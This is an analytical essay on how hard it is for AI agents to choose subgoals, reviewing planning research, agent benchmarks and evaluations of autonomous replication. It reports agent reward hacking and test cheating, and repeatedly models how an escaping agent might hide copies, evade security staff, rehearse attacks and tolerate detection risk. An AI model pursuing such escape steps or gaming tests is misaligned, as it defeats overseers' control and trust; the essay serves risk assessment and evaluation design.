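| Move | A on B first | B on C first | Both from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B to the table | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
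| 5 | A onto B | A onto B | |

In the first plan, the robot achieves its first subgoal at move 2 but then can't move B, because A is on top of it. In the second plan, it achieves its first subgoal immediately, but A is now under two other blocks. In both cases, the robot has to undo the subgoal it achieved.

Achieving a subgoal can even take the robot further from its aim. It starts three moves from the finished stack, but if it puts B onto C first, it is then four moves away. A tester who scored each subgoal separately would still count that move as progress.

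Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals *serializable* if the agent can satisfy them in some order without ever violating one it has already satisfied. Whether the subgoals in Sussman's blocks problem are serializable depends on how the robot satisfies the first one, putting B onto C. The robot can finish without undoing anything if it clears C off A first, but not if it moves B straight onto C while C is still on A.

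Korf attributed the conflict to the choice of subgoals, not to the blocks themselves. He proposed adding a third subgoal, that the bottom block (here C) be on the table. The robot can then put C on the table, B on C and A on B without undoing anything. The two original subgoals are part of the finished stack, but the robot has to find the third itself. Once found, the rule of starting with the bottom block works for other stacks too.

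Some puzzles have no such easy fix. On a Rubik's Cube, natural subgoals include putting each small cube in its place, but every published method that Korf knew of temporarily moves pieces that are already correct. He also tested whether counting correct pieces indicates progress. For each of the 3,674,160 possible arrangements of a 2 × 2 × 2 cube, he calculated the distance from the solution and compared it with four plausible measures of progress. None correlated positively with closeness to the solution. Arrangements that scored nearly as well as the solved cube were further from it than the average arrangement.

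An agent with several convergent subgoals could have similar conflicts. For example, it might win a large following, and the publicity might lead someone to discover its hidden copy. The agent could not predict this from its follower count.

### How hard the right subgoals are to find

Planning researchers have also asked how hard it is to identify subgoals that an agent can't avoid. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) defines a *landmark* as a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that achieves the goal. In Sussman's puzzle, "nothing is on top of A" is a landmark because the robot has to pick A up.

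Deciding whether a given fact is a landmark has been proved to be *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for the whole class. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

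Landmarks are hard to identify because the planner has to rule out every plan that avoids a fact to show that the fact is a landmark. That amounts to removing all the actions that would make the fact true and proving that no plan remains, which can be as hard as the original planning problem. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding which of two landmarks has to come first is equally hard.

A convergent subgoal isn't always a landmark. For example, an agent that can steal computing power may not need money. So knowing that a subgoal is often useful doesn't settle whether the agent's current plan requires it.

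Planning researchers call subroutines *options*. An option specifies where it can start, what to do and when to stop, so "go to the door" could be one. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) proved that it is *NP-hard* to choose the smallest set of options that lets a standard planning method finish within a given number of passes, even if every action has a predictable result.

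NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right evidence. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Jinnai and colleagues proved their result using the known hard problem of deciding whether a few sets from a large collection can together cover every item on a list. Each option is like one of these sets because it speeds up planning from only some states.

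Even finding a set of options close to the smallest is hard in general. Jinnai and colleagues developed approximation methods but conceded that these take more computation than solving the original planning problem. Looking for the best way to divide a task can therefore take more computation than doing the task undivided.

### Hard in the worst case

These results concern methods that must work on every possible problem, so they don't show that an agent will usually find it hard to choose subgoals. A method that fails on rare, contrived problems may still work on nearly all the problems people have in practice. For example, people open shops and organise weddings even though they can't solve every planning problem quickly.

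An agent also doesn't need a complete list of landmarks or the smallest set of options. *The More the Merrier?!* (2020) explains that programs that look for landmarks usually settle for some of them. Hoffmann and colleagues found landmarks and their likely order with quick approximations, then used them to suggest to existing planners what to achieve next. Across eight kinds of problem, two versions of the planner FF became consistently faster, sometimes dramatically, and the planner LPG became faster on about half. The plans were usually slightly longer.

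Their notion of a *reasonable order* also deals with Sussman's puzzle. It puts landmark X before landmark Y if a planner that achieved Y first would have to undo Y to achieve X, and then achieve Y again. For the blocks, this gives the three-move plan of clearing A, putting B on C, and then putting A on B.

A planner can also use landmarks without having to pursue them one by one. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a program that keeps searching for the original goal and uses landmarks to guide the search. A badly chosen subgoal then does less harm, because the planner doesn't have to achieve it before continuing.

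The experimental results on options are also better than the worst case. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that in simple experiments, options chosen by the approximation methods sped up planning almost as much as the best possible ones, although finding them this way still took too much computation to be practical.

Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, defined a measure of a planning problem's difficulty, called *width*, and gave a simple search method whose running time grows exponentially with width. Many standard test problems have a small width when the goal is a single fact, such as one block being on another, so the method solves them fairly quickly. Lipovetzky and Geffner also used it to divide goals with several facts into subgoals.

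The guarantee for single facts resembles the case for component tests. An agent might reliably achieve any one checkable condition a tester chose but have difficulty achieving several together. Lipovetzky and Geffner's success with larger goals suggests this difficulty is often manageable, at least when the planner knows what every action does.

### Learning the subgoals from text

Agents built on language models have a further advantage because they can draw subgoals from their training text, which contains business guides, technical manuals, and histories of people who gained money and influence. The text probably also includes Bostrom's list of convergent goals and METR's account of how an agent might support itself. In the example with ten candidates, an agent that had learned the usual sequence from text could begin near the bottom of the table, with 243 paths to search instead of 174,960.

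Convergent subgoals suit this kind of learning especially well because they help with many aims, so someone who has worked out how to achieve one can reuse the answer. Jinnai and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of options for a range of tasks is also NP-hard, but an agent doesn't need to find a set from scratch if people have already found a good one by trial and error.

Korf's work on the Rubik's Cube is an exact example of the same advantage. His program looked for *macros*, fixed sequences of moves that may disturb correct pieces but put them back by the end. A single search from the solved cube found every macro the program needed, and it took about as long as solving one scrambled cube without macros. The program could then solve any scrambled cube without further search, by looking up a macro in a table for each subgoal in turn and applying it.

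This is a strong reply to the claim that choosing subgoals must be difficult for an agent seeking money or computing power. The usual order of the subgoals is well known, and Simon's reply about recurring tasks also applies.

But the reply relies on the new situation being similar to the old ones. A Rubik's Cube always turns in the same way, whereas the rules for opening an account can change after a model's training ends, and an agent's own circumstances may not match anything in its training text. The agent might have learned that people usually raise money before renting a server, but not that, in its case, the payment would alert the one person looking for it.

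### When the plan has to change

Revising a plan doesn't necessarily take much searching. Suppose the agent with ten candidates has reached its first two subgoals when someone blocks the route to the third. If one of the seven unused candidates would also complete the aim in four steps, the agent can find it by searching at most 7 × 81 = 567 paths. The search stays small because the first two subgoals still hold and the replacement is on the list.

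An opponent may undo subgoals an agent has already achieved and anticipate its next ones. For example, security staff who find a hidden copy of the agent can close the account that paid for it. They can also read the same published material as the agent and watch the usual routes. The better known a sequence of subgoals is, the easier it is to guard against, so an agent may get the least help from its training text when somebody competent is trying to stop it.

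Preparing for every response also takes a lot of work. Suppose a plan has three stages, and an opponent can respond in any of five ways after each of the first two. To cover every response, the agent must prepare 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 stage plans instead of three. It could avoid most of this work by waiting to see what the opponent does, but then it has to notice the response and choose the next step in time.

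The agent also has to decide how much of the old plan to keep. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) treats this as a problem of thresholds. For example, if a new plan would be worth less than giving up, the agent should repair the old plan only as long as that is worth more than giving up. The rule is clear if the agent can estimate these values, but estimating them is a large part of planning judgment. An agent that loses a bank account may not know whether the bank made a routine check or someone discovered its whole operation.

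### How well language models choose subgoals

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) separately tests how well agents choose subgoals, carry them out and revise them. It uses 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the user's home store. Experts had already marked the essential stages of each task, and the researchers turned these into short plans averaging about three subgoals. The main model was OpenAI's small, inexpensive GPT-5 nano.

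The model seldom omitted a necessary step. When it planned in ordinary language, it left out 4.2% of the steps in the human plans and partly covered another 5.7%. It more often added steps. Its plans averaged 5.5 subgoals, and 29.4% of its steps matched nothing in the human plan. When it had to plan in PDDL, a formal language in which planners must state each action's conditions and effects, it left out 2.2% of the human steps, and only 15.4% of its own steps were unmatched.

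Aghzal and colleagues then gave the model the human plans, so it no longer had to choose the subgoals. It still completed only 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and it sometimes repeated an action that had already failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the same plans, at 29.2% and 17.3%.

For these models and tasks, carrying out the steps was harder than choosing them. The earlier formula, (c · s)^n, gives a rough estimate of the difference. With human plans, c is 1 and n is about 3, so a success rate of 36.4% implies that the model completed each subgoal about 71% of the time. When the model writes its own plans in ordinary language, c is about 90%, even if we count every omitted or partly covered step as a bad choice. This estimate treats the steps as independent and ignores the effect of unnecessary ones, but it suggests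 that better execution would have helped more than better choices.

The results on revision were more mixed. If attempts at a subgoal kept failing, the model could keep the old plan or write a new one. One round of this substantially improved success, but the revised plans resembled the human plans less. In PDDL, the share of human steps missing from the plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Apparently a plan can work better even when it compares less well with an expert's, perhaps because the model had learned how the website behaved. Gemini gained very little from being allowed to replan.

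These findings are evidence against the claim that choosing subgoals is always the hard part, but the tasks were a weak test of it because they were short, had definite goals, and used websites that weren't designed to obstruct the agent. The results also depend on GPT-5 nano's judgments of whether agents had completed each subgoal and task, though the team checked a sample by hand. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes in execution, so its remaining failures could come mostly from choosing subgoals poorly.

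Web agents also often lose track of their plan as new information arrives, according to *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Having Google's Gemini plan explicitly while it worked raised its success rate by about ten percentage points on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks. In a separate experiment, training Google's smaller Gemma3-12B with rewards for reaching milestones raised its success rate from 6.4% to 43.0%.

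The second result shows how much training on intermediate goals can help, even when an agent has been failing at nearly everything. We can't tell from it whether Gemma became better at choosing milestones or only at reaching them. Either would raise its score on familiar web tasks, but only better choices would help much when an opponent had made the usual milestones useless.

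## Whether repeated checking can replace judgment

An agent that chooses a bad step can still succeed if it notices the mistake and tries something else. When trying and checking take little effort, it may not need much planning judgment. Ryan Greenblatt made this case in spring 2026 in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. ("SWE" means software engineering.) He thinks agents have quite bad judgment but can often do software projects that would take a person months or years, as long as the projects are easy to verify and don't require many new ideas.

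### Why a cheap check helps twice

Suppose an agent has to write a faster replacement for an existing program. It can run the old program thousands of times and record the outputs to use as tests. Then it writes some code, runs the tests and works on whatever failed. It may misread a feature or waste a day on a bad design, but the tests will keep failing until it tries something else. Greenblatt adds that several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's misunderstanding doesn't ruin the project.

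A check that takes little effort also helps before the agent starts work, because the developer can use the same kind of check to train it. Greenblatt says he had underestimated this combination. He sorts tasks into three classes, which the table illustrates.

| Class of task | Who can check it cheaply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | The developer and the agent | Make a program give the same outputs as an older one |
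| Checkable in training, but not easily by the agent | The developer | Predict the result of an experiment that the developer has already run |
| Harder to check | Neither | Choose a promising research direction |

He thinks that agents' performance drops much more between the top and middle rows than between the middle and bottom rows. If he is right, an exact success condition helps an agent much less when the agent can't apply it during the work.

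That matters for convergent subgoals such as keeping a copy of the agent hidden. A tester playing the security staff knows whether they have noticed the copy, but the agent doesn't know and may have no way to find out. So the subgoal can be a checkable task for the tester and still belong in the middle row for the agent.

Greenblatt estimated that agents' 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on easy-to-verify software tasks needing few new ideas than on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of about 4, and he thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. As of 1 March, he put the horizon on such tasks between a month and several years. Multiplying METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks, which roughly agrees with that range. But Greenblatt based his estimate on his own projects and a few demonstrations by others, not on a curve fitted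 to hundreds of tasks. He also thought the horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

He expects the horizon on these tasks to grow faster and faster. If an agent can always notice and repair its mistakes, a longer project takes more time but isn't much more likely to fail. Beyond some level of skill, each doubling of the horizon should therefore be easier than the one before.

Agents do much worse on ordinary work. In *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026), Greenblatt guessed that the best agents would match an AI company's engineers on tasks of about five hours, if the tasks were picked at random from the company's engineering work with more weight given to valuable ones. He saw little progress on tasks that are very hard to verify or conceptually tricky.

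### Months of work with poor priorities

Greenblatt tested his view by building software that coordinates many agents on one project. He gave it two software projects, each of which he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One result rivalled a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative, and the code quality was low. He didn't name the projects, so nobody else can check these estimates.

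The agents planned poorly. They often chose bad priorities and tended to consider themselves finished before attempting any serious improvements. Greenblatt had to remind them which measures of progress mattered most and nudge them to keep going. He thought that even a person who knew little about the project could help a lot with 15 minutes of advice a day, because the agents lost track of the overall aims. Still, their bad choices weren't catastrophic, because they kept iterating.

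Greenblatt had also spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue, which measures to use and what infrastructure to build on. That is little time for a project of several months, but the guidance covered some of the most important choices. His projects show that agents can get far with poor judgment after a person has chosen the direction. An agent acting alone would have to make those choices itself, so it would need better judgment.

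Retrying helped much less on a task in AI research, where the agents had to improve something people had already optimised well. They made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. Greenblatt says that they were bad at finding good ideas, deciding which to investigate and dividing their time among them, so they mostly made small adjustments. In safety research, where the agents' poor judgment was also his main obstacle, he partly compensated by having them do the work much more thoroughly. He describes this as "effectively doing more low value work".

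He expects this weakness to last longer than others. By "taste" and "judgment" he means making good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, including but not limited to planning. He suspects that good judgment in one field doesn't carry over well to others. If so, in fields where developers haven't done much reinforcement learning, judgment improves mainly through *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. But he thought pretraining might advance especially fast in 2026, and by April he believed it accounted for much of the improvement in the newest models.

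### Easy to check or easy to divide

One commenter on Greenblatt's essay offered a different explanation for the long horizons. The tasks are easy to check, but they are also easy to divide among workers who know little about the whole project. A huge team could probably rebuild a program that would take one person years, even if each member left after a few days. A newcomer could pick one failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, write a fix, and run the other tests to make sure nothing else has broken.

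The commenter therefore proposed measuring a task by how long each worker on such a team would need to stay. By that measure, the tasks that impressed Greenblatt might be only a few days or a week long. The commenter also expected the imaginary team to make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and to write code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly how agents' projects turn out.

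Greenblatt broadly agreed, and replied that he had in mind agents costing no more than the people they replaced, not unlimited numbers of them. He also thought agents might become unusually good at working in such teams, since they can already absorb a complicated written record very quickly. An agent that could match a team of one-week workers might be much more useful than the term "one-week horizon" suggests.

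This explanation makes the results weaker evidence about planning judgment. From a failing test, the agent learns both that something is wrong and what small, definite job to do next, so a suite of a thousand tests is close to a ready-made list of subgoals. An agent trying to escape its developer's control wouldn't have such a list. It might know that nobody has yet granted it access to a server, but not whether to write to an administrator, look for a flaw in the software or wait.

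### The forecast for the end of 2026

Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on reasonably difficult tasks of this kind would be "years to decades". To grow from 240 hours to a working year (about 2,000 hours) in ten months, the horizon would have to double about every three months, slightly faster than the four-month doubling on METR's suite. To reach a decade, it would have to double about every seven weeks.

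The best evidence on the forecast comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original program, read the documentation and score its own code against the visible tests any number of times. On average, the benchmark keeps 34% of the tests hidden, and an agent solves a task only if it passes every test. These conditions are close to ideal for repeated trial and checking.

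Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking they count as failures. Epoch AI believes an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks without AI. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks overall, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%. No model solved any of the largest programs, although failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

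Epoch AI thinks the most complex of these programs would take an engineer months, so the models fell short of a horizon of years. That doesn't refute Greenblatt, because stronger models have come out since, the agents ran in simple software, and a single wrong output counts as failure. But the results may overstate the models' ability, since the models have probably seen some of the original code in training. Epoch AI doubts that this explains most of their success, because the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they did seem to have memorised.

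Other forecasts for the year show a similar contrast between kinds of task. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, scored ten predictions its author had made in January. AI was clearly ahead of schedule in mathematics, but no agent was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. The author put this down to agents' limited reliability and judgment. Even a child's birthday party was doubtful, although every part of the job seemed within reach. The author had chosen milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and thinks this made them easier for AI.

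### How much retrying can do

A simple calculation shows when retrying can make up for bad choices. Suppose that each try at a step succeeds with probability p, that tries are independent, and that the agent always notices a failure. Then:

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 20%, the agent succeeds within 20 tries with probability 1 − 0.8^20, or about 0.988. If the task has ten such steps, the agent's chance of completing them all is about one in ten million with one try at each step, and 89% with up to 20 tries at each.

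Now suppose that each failure has a probability r of ending the undertaking, perhaps because somebody notices and switches the agent off. A try can succeed, with probability p, or end everything, with probability (1 − p) · r. Otherwise the agent simply tries again. If it can keep trying for as long as it survives, then:

P(success) = p / (p + (1 − p) · r)

When p is 20%, the agent's chance of success is at most about 71% if r is 10% and 33% if r is 50%, however many times it tries. When r is 10%, five tries already give it a 58% chance.

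The table shows the chance of completing ten steps, with unlimited tries, for an agent that makes good choices 20% of the time and one that makes them 60% of the time. It assumes that a good choice always succeeds.

| Chance that a failure ends the undertaking | Good choices 20% of the time | Good choices 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.002% | 5.6% |

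When failure is harmless, better judgment only saves time. The weaker agent needs an average of five tries per step, while the stronger one needs fewer than two. But the stronger agent is about 15 times more likely to succeed if one failure in ten is fatal.

Real tries aren't independent. Greenblatt notes that a 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks, and that an agent tends to succeed or fail consistently on any given task. In the extreme case, an agent with a 20% success rate succeeds on the same fifth of the tasks every time, so 20 tries would be no better than one. But an agent that learns from each failure may do better on its next try than the calculation assumes.

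The agent may also fail to notice a failure. Suppose it keeps trying until an attempt passes its check, but the check wrongly passes a fraction f of bad attempts. The same formula, with f in place of r, gives the share of accepted results that are good. If p is 20% and f is 10%, then 29% of accepted results are bad. Allowing more tries doesn't reduce this share, because the agent stops at the first attempt that passes.

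### Which subgoals allow another try

The subgoals of an escaping agent differ a great deal in whether it would notice a failure and whether it could recover.

| Subgoal | Would the agent notice a failure? | Could it try again? |
|---|---|---|
| Get a newly installed copy to answer a prompt | Yes, in seconds | Yes |
| Find a flaw in a program that it can run privately | Yes | Yes, and nobody sees the failures |
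| Persuade an administrator to grant access | Often, from the reply | Perhaps not, if the administrator reports it |
| Keep a copy hidden | Perhaps only when someone shuts it down | Perhaps not, if people are now looking for other copies |
| Decide what "influence" should mean | No, since there is nothing to check | Yes, but without learning which choice was better |

An agent can sometimes make a dangerous step safer by practising. It could test an attack thousands of times on its own copy of a program, then use it once on the real target. Greenblatt writes in *My picture of the present in AI* that many difficult parts of hacking suit AI well, because they are fairly easy to check and many agents can work on them at once. The agent would still run a risk if the real system differed from its copy or if somebody was monitoring the real system. Persuasion is harder to practise, because the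 agent could rehearse with a language model playing the administrator but wouldn't know how closely the model resembled the real person.

The chance that a failure is fatal also depends on the undertaking as a whole. A criminal who uses agents for ransomware can attack hundreds of companies, and a failure at one seldom prevents an attack on the next, so repeated attempts could make up for a lot of bad judgment. But an agent inside one developer's systems has a single opponent, who may change all its defenses after the first attempt.

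### Passing the tests without doing the job

METR has compared automatic tests with human reviewers twice. The earlier comparison, its *Research Update* of August 2025, used an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. The agent attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then examined 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that the projects could not have used any of them as they stood. The four that passed needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, mostly to fix missing tests, poor documentation and formatting.

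In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software whose solutions can be graded by tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions to 95 of the problems, written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they weren't told which solutions were written by humans.

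The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so even experts applying the same project's standards often disagree. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for this. After the adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. Some solutions were rejected for poor style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Across successive models, the maintainers' scores also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, though METR considers this weak evidence.

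The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers. If the models could also have revised their work after a review, maintainers might have accepted many more of their solutions. But each check would then have taken an expert's time, and the task would no longer have been easy to verify.

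In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when agents can check their work repeatedly. The 30 tasks ranged from a data-reading program of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Agents could run visible tests of each feature and revise their code many times. Hidden tests then combined the features. For a database, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and the hidden tests included queries that did both.

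Nearly all the agents eventually passed almost all the visible tests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the difference grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size only roughly predicted the difference. Further rounds of revision didn't reliably reduce the difference and sometimes increased it. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the test inputs in a table.

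Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. But some of it probably came from agents trying and failing to make the features work together. Either way, the agent was passing the tests it could see, so further checking couldn't reveal what was wrong. Stronger models had smaller differences, and in MirrorCode some agents passed all the hidden tests too. MirrorCode's visible tests exercise the whole program, and the agent can compare its work with the original on any input. Retrying seems to work well when the check covers nearly everything that matters, and much less well when it covers only the parts.

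Results from a different benchmark suggest that the agent that passes the most tests isn't necessarily the best at the job. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks by the basic standard, at 56.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5%. When the score also included design preferences and a judge's view of the code's taste, GPT-5.5 fell to 15.9% and Fable 5 led with 29.1%. The benchmark's own publisher reported these figures, and another judge might have rated the code differently.

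Kwa and colleagues' finding that agents do worse on messier tasks fits this pattern. Success fell by about 8 percentage points per messiness factor, and they expected writing a good research paper to involve at least 9 factors. If this trend continued, success on a task with 9 factors would be about 46 points lower than on an equally long task of average messiness for their suite. This estimate goes slightly beyond their data. It also pools all the factors, from limited resources to real-time coordination, so it doesn't show how much of the drop would come from a lack of feedback.

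### When the check needs a judge

Even when a task has an automatic check, someone may have to judge whether a pass should count. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. The table gives the model's 50% time horizon under three ways of treating those runs.

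| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The longest estimate is at least 24 times the shortest, although the model's behavior was the same in every row. METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of its rivals.

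The most informative row depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that hopes to have the model do its programming should count cheating as failure, because it wants working programs. Someone worried about escape might care more about the cheating itself, since a model that can extract hidden source code from a test environment has shown a skill that an escaping agent could use. Even then, 270 hours would not be a sensible estimate of how long a task the model can do.

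An agent checking its own work has a similar problem. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt reports that having other agents inspect the work often gets rid of cheating, but that sometimes they all claim the cheat is acceptable or can't be removed. Groups of agents can also come to believe something false, such as that a task is impossible. He finds that adding a person, even one who knows little about the project, helps substantially. An agent that had escaped its developer would have no such person to ask, and more checking by its own copies wouldn't correct a mistake they all shared.

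## What tests of single steps and of whole undertakings show

Suppose an undertaking has five steps and an agent completes each one 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes all five about 33% of the time (0.8^5). It scores well on single steps but fails at the whole undertaking in about two attempts out of three. Even that rate depends on somebody having already chosen the right five steps.

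Real steps usually aren't independent, so we can infer even less from the component scores. Suppose an agent passes each of five steps in 80% of attempts. If all the failures fall in the same attempts, because it misunderstood the job, it still finishes 80% of the time. If each step fails in a different fifth of the attempts, it never finishes. Component tests also tend to start from a clean state, while an agent doing the whole job starts each step with any errors left by the previous one.

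We therefore need results from both kinds of test on similar undertakings. Hardly anyone has run both on exactly the same task, so most available comparisons are rough and depend a lot on who chose the steps.

### Estimating the whole from its milestones

Agents almost never succeed in end-to-end tests of dangerous undertakings. If an agent's true success rate is 1 in 10,000, a tester could run the task thousands of times without seeing a success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this problem that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024. The tester divides the task into ordered *milestones*, prepares the state that the agent should be in at the start of each one, and runs the agent from there several times. Multiplying the milestones' success rates gives an estimate for the whole task. Four milestones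 at 10% each give 1 in 10,000, and about a hundred short runs per milestone would be enough to measure each rate roughly.

One of DeepMind's tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone. From this, Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the task in a single attempt was very probably below 1 in 2,700.

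The main criticism of the method is that an agent may not need the tester's milestones. Suppose the milestones for publishing a website are renting a server, installing the software and uploading the pages. An agent that uses a free hosting service could fail the first two and still publish the site. As Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note, Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. Højmark's team had tried the method on ten short tasks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the estimates were usually close. When only the final answer counted, the true success rate was outside the estimate's margin of error for seven of the ten tasks.

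DeepMind also had a fallback for milestones that an agent never passed. The agent suggested several actions at each point, an expert picked the first one likely to make progress, and the team scored the expert's help in bits. The expert supplied some of the agent's planning judgment, but the score doesn't measure how much of it the agent lacked, because each choice adds at least one bit even if the agent's first suggestion was fine. Adding ten trivial steps to a task adds ten bits without making the task noticeably harder, so nobody can convert the score into a chance of success.

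This evidence doesn't fully support either view. The tester's choice of steps clearly affected the estimates, as critics of component tests would expect. But the agents did better when they could choose their own route, so a test that prescribes the steps can underestimate an agent's ability. However, the tasks were short and had definite answers, and in a long undertaking, choosing its own route might do an agent more harm than good.

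### What a clean sheet can rule out

Developers also use component tests to argue that an agent is safe. An agent that fails every attempt at every milestone, a result Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a *clean sheet*, seems unlikely to complete the whole task. They show that this inference depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

Suppose a task has four milestones, the agent has a 5% chance of passing a milestone on each try, and it can make 100 tries in total.

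| What a failed try costs the agent | Chance of finishing within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| All its progress, so it starts again from the first milestone | About 0.06% |
| Only the try | About 74% |

The difference is so large because an agent that loses all its progress when it fails has to pass four milestones in a row. While the risk is small, doubling the number of tries roughly doubles the risk for that agent, but multiplies the risk by up to 16 for an agent that keeps its progress.

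Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to DeepMind's forty failures on "Implement paper". They conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of finishing is at most 1% over 185 tries if every failure sends it back to the start, but over only 10 tries if it keeps its progress.

An agent trying to escape would probably keep some of its progress when a later step failed. For example, a file it had copied would still exist after a payment failed, although someone investigating the payment might find and delete it. A test in which no agent escapes is therefore much less reassuring about an agent that can keep trying than about one that gets a single attempt. This weakens the inference that Kinniment and colleagues drew in 2023 from their agents' failure at most of the tasks related to autonomous replication.

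Even the small guarantees depend on three assumptions that milestone tests don't check: there is no other route to the goal, the agent doesn't improve as it works, and the situations it meets are no easier than those the tester prepared. An agent good at finding other routes, which is part of planning judgment, would violate the first assumption. Someone who thinks component tests miss planning judgment therefore has reason to distrust failures on those tests as well as successes.

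### Replication in stages

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested agents on the steps of self-replication with a benchmark called RepliBench. The benchmark covers abilities similar to those in Kinniment and colleagues' definition of autonomous replication and adaptation. AISI divided self-replication into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power and the money for it, copying the model onto the new machines, and remaining on them. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

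AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These results are strong evidence that people can turn convergent subgoals into graded tasks and that agents improve quickly at them. The figures stop in 2025, so current agents may do better.

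AISI chose the steps, however, and an average over steps can be misleading. The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. Suppose a task has four independent stages. An agent that succeeds at each stage 60% of the time completes all four about 13% of the time. An agent with success rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30% has the same average but completes all four less than 9% of the time.

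AISI adds that its tasks are simplified and that the models it tested were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected. It also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. RepliBench therefore supports premise 2 of the argument from convergent subgoals, that the subgoals are checkable, but it does not show that models with good scores have a dangerous capability. Testing that would require giving an agent the whole undertaking in a sealed simulation, without the list of stages.

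AISI's biology tests come closer to a direct comparison. Agents had to design a *plasmid*, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the necessary sequences in online databases, an important step, even when the instructions didn't name the sequences or say where to look. But they struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. This result favours the critics but isn't decisive, because the agents may have got the order wrong through ignorance of biology rather than poor planning.

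### A simulated network from end to end

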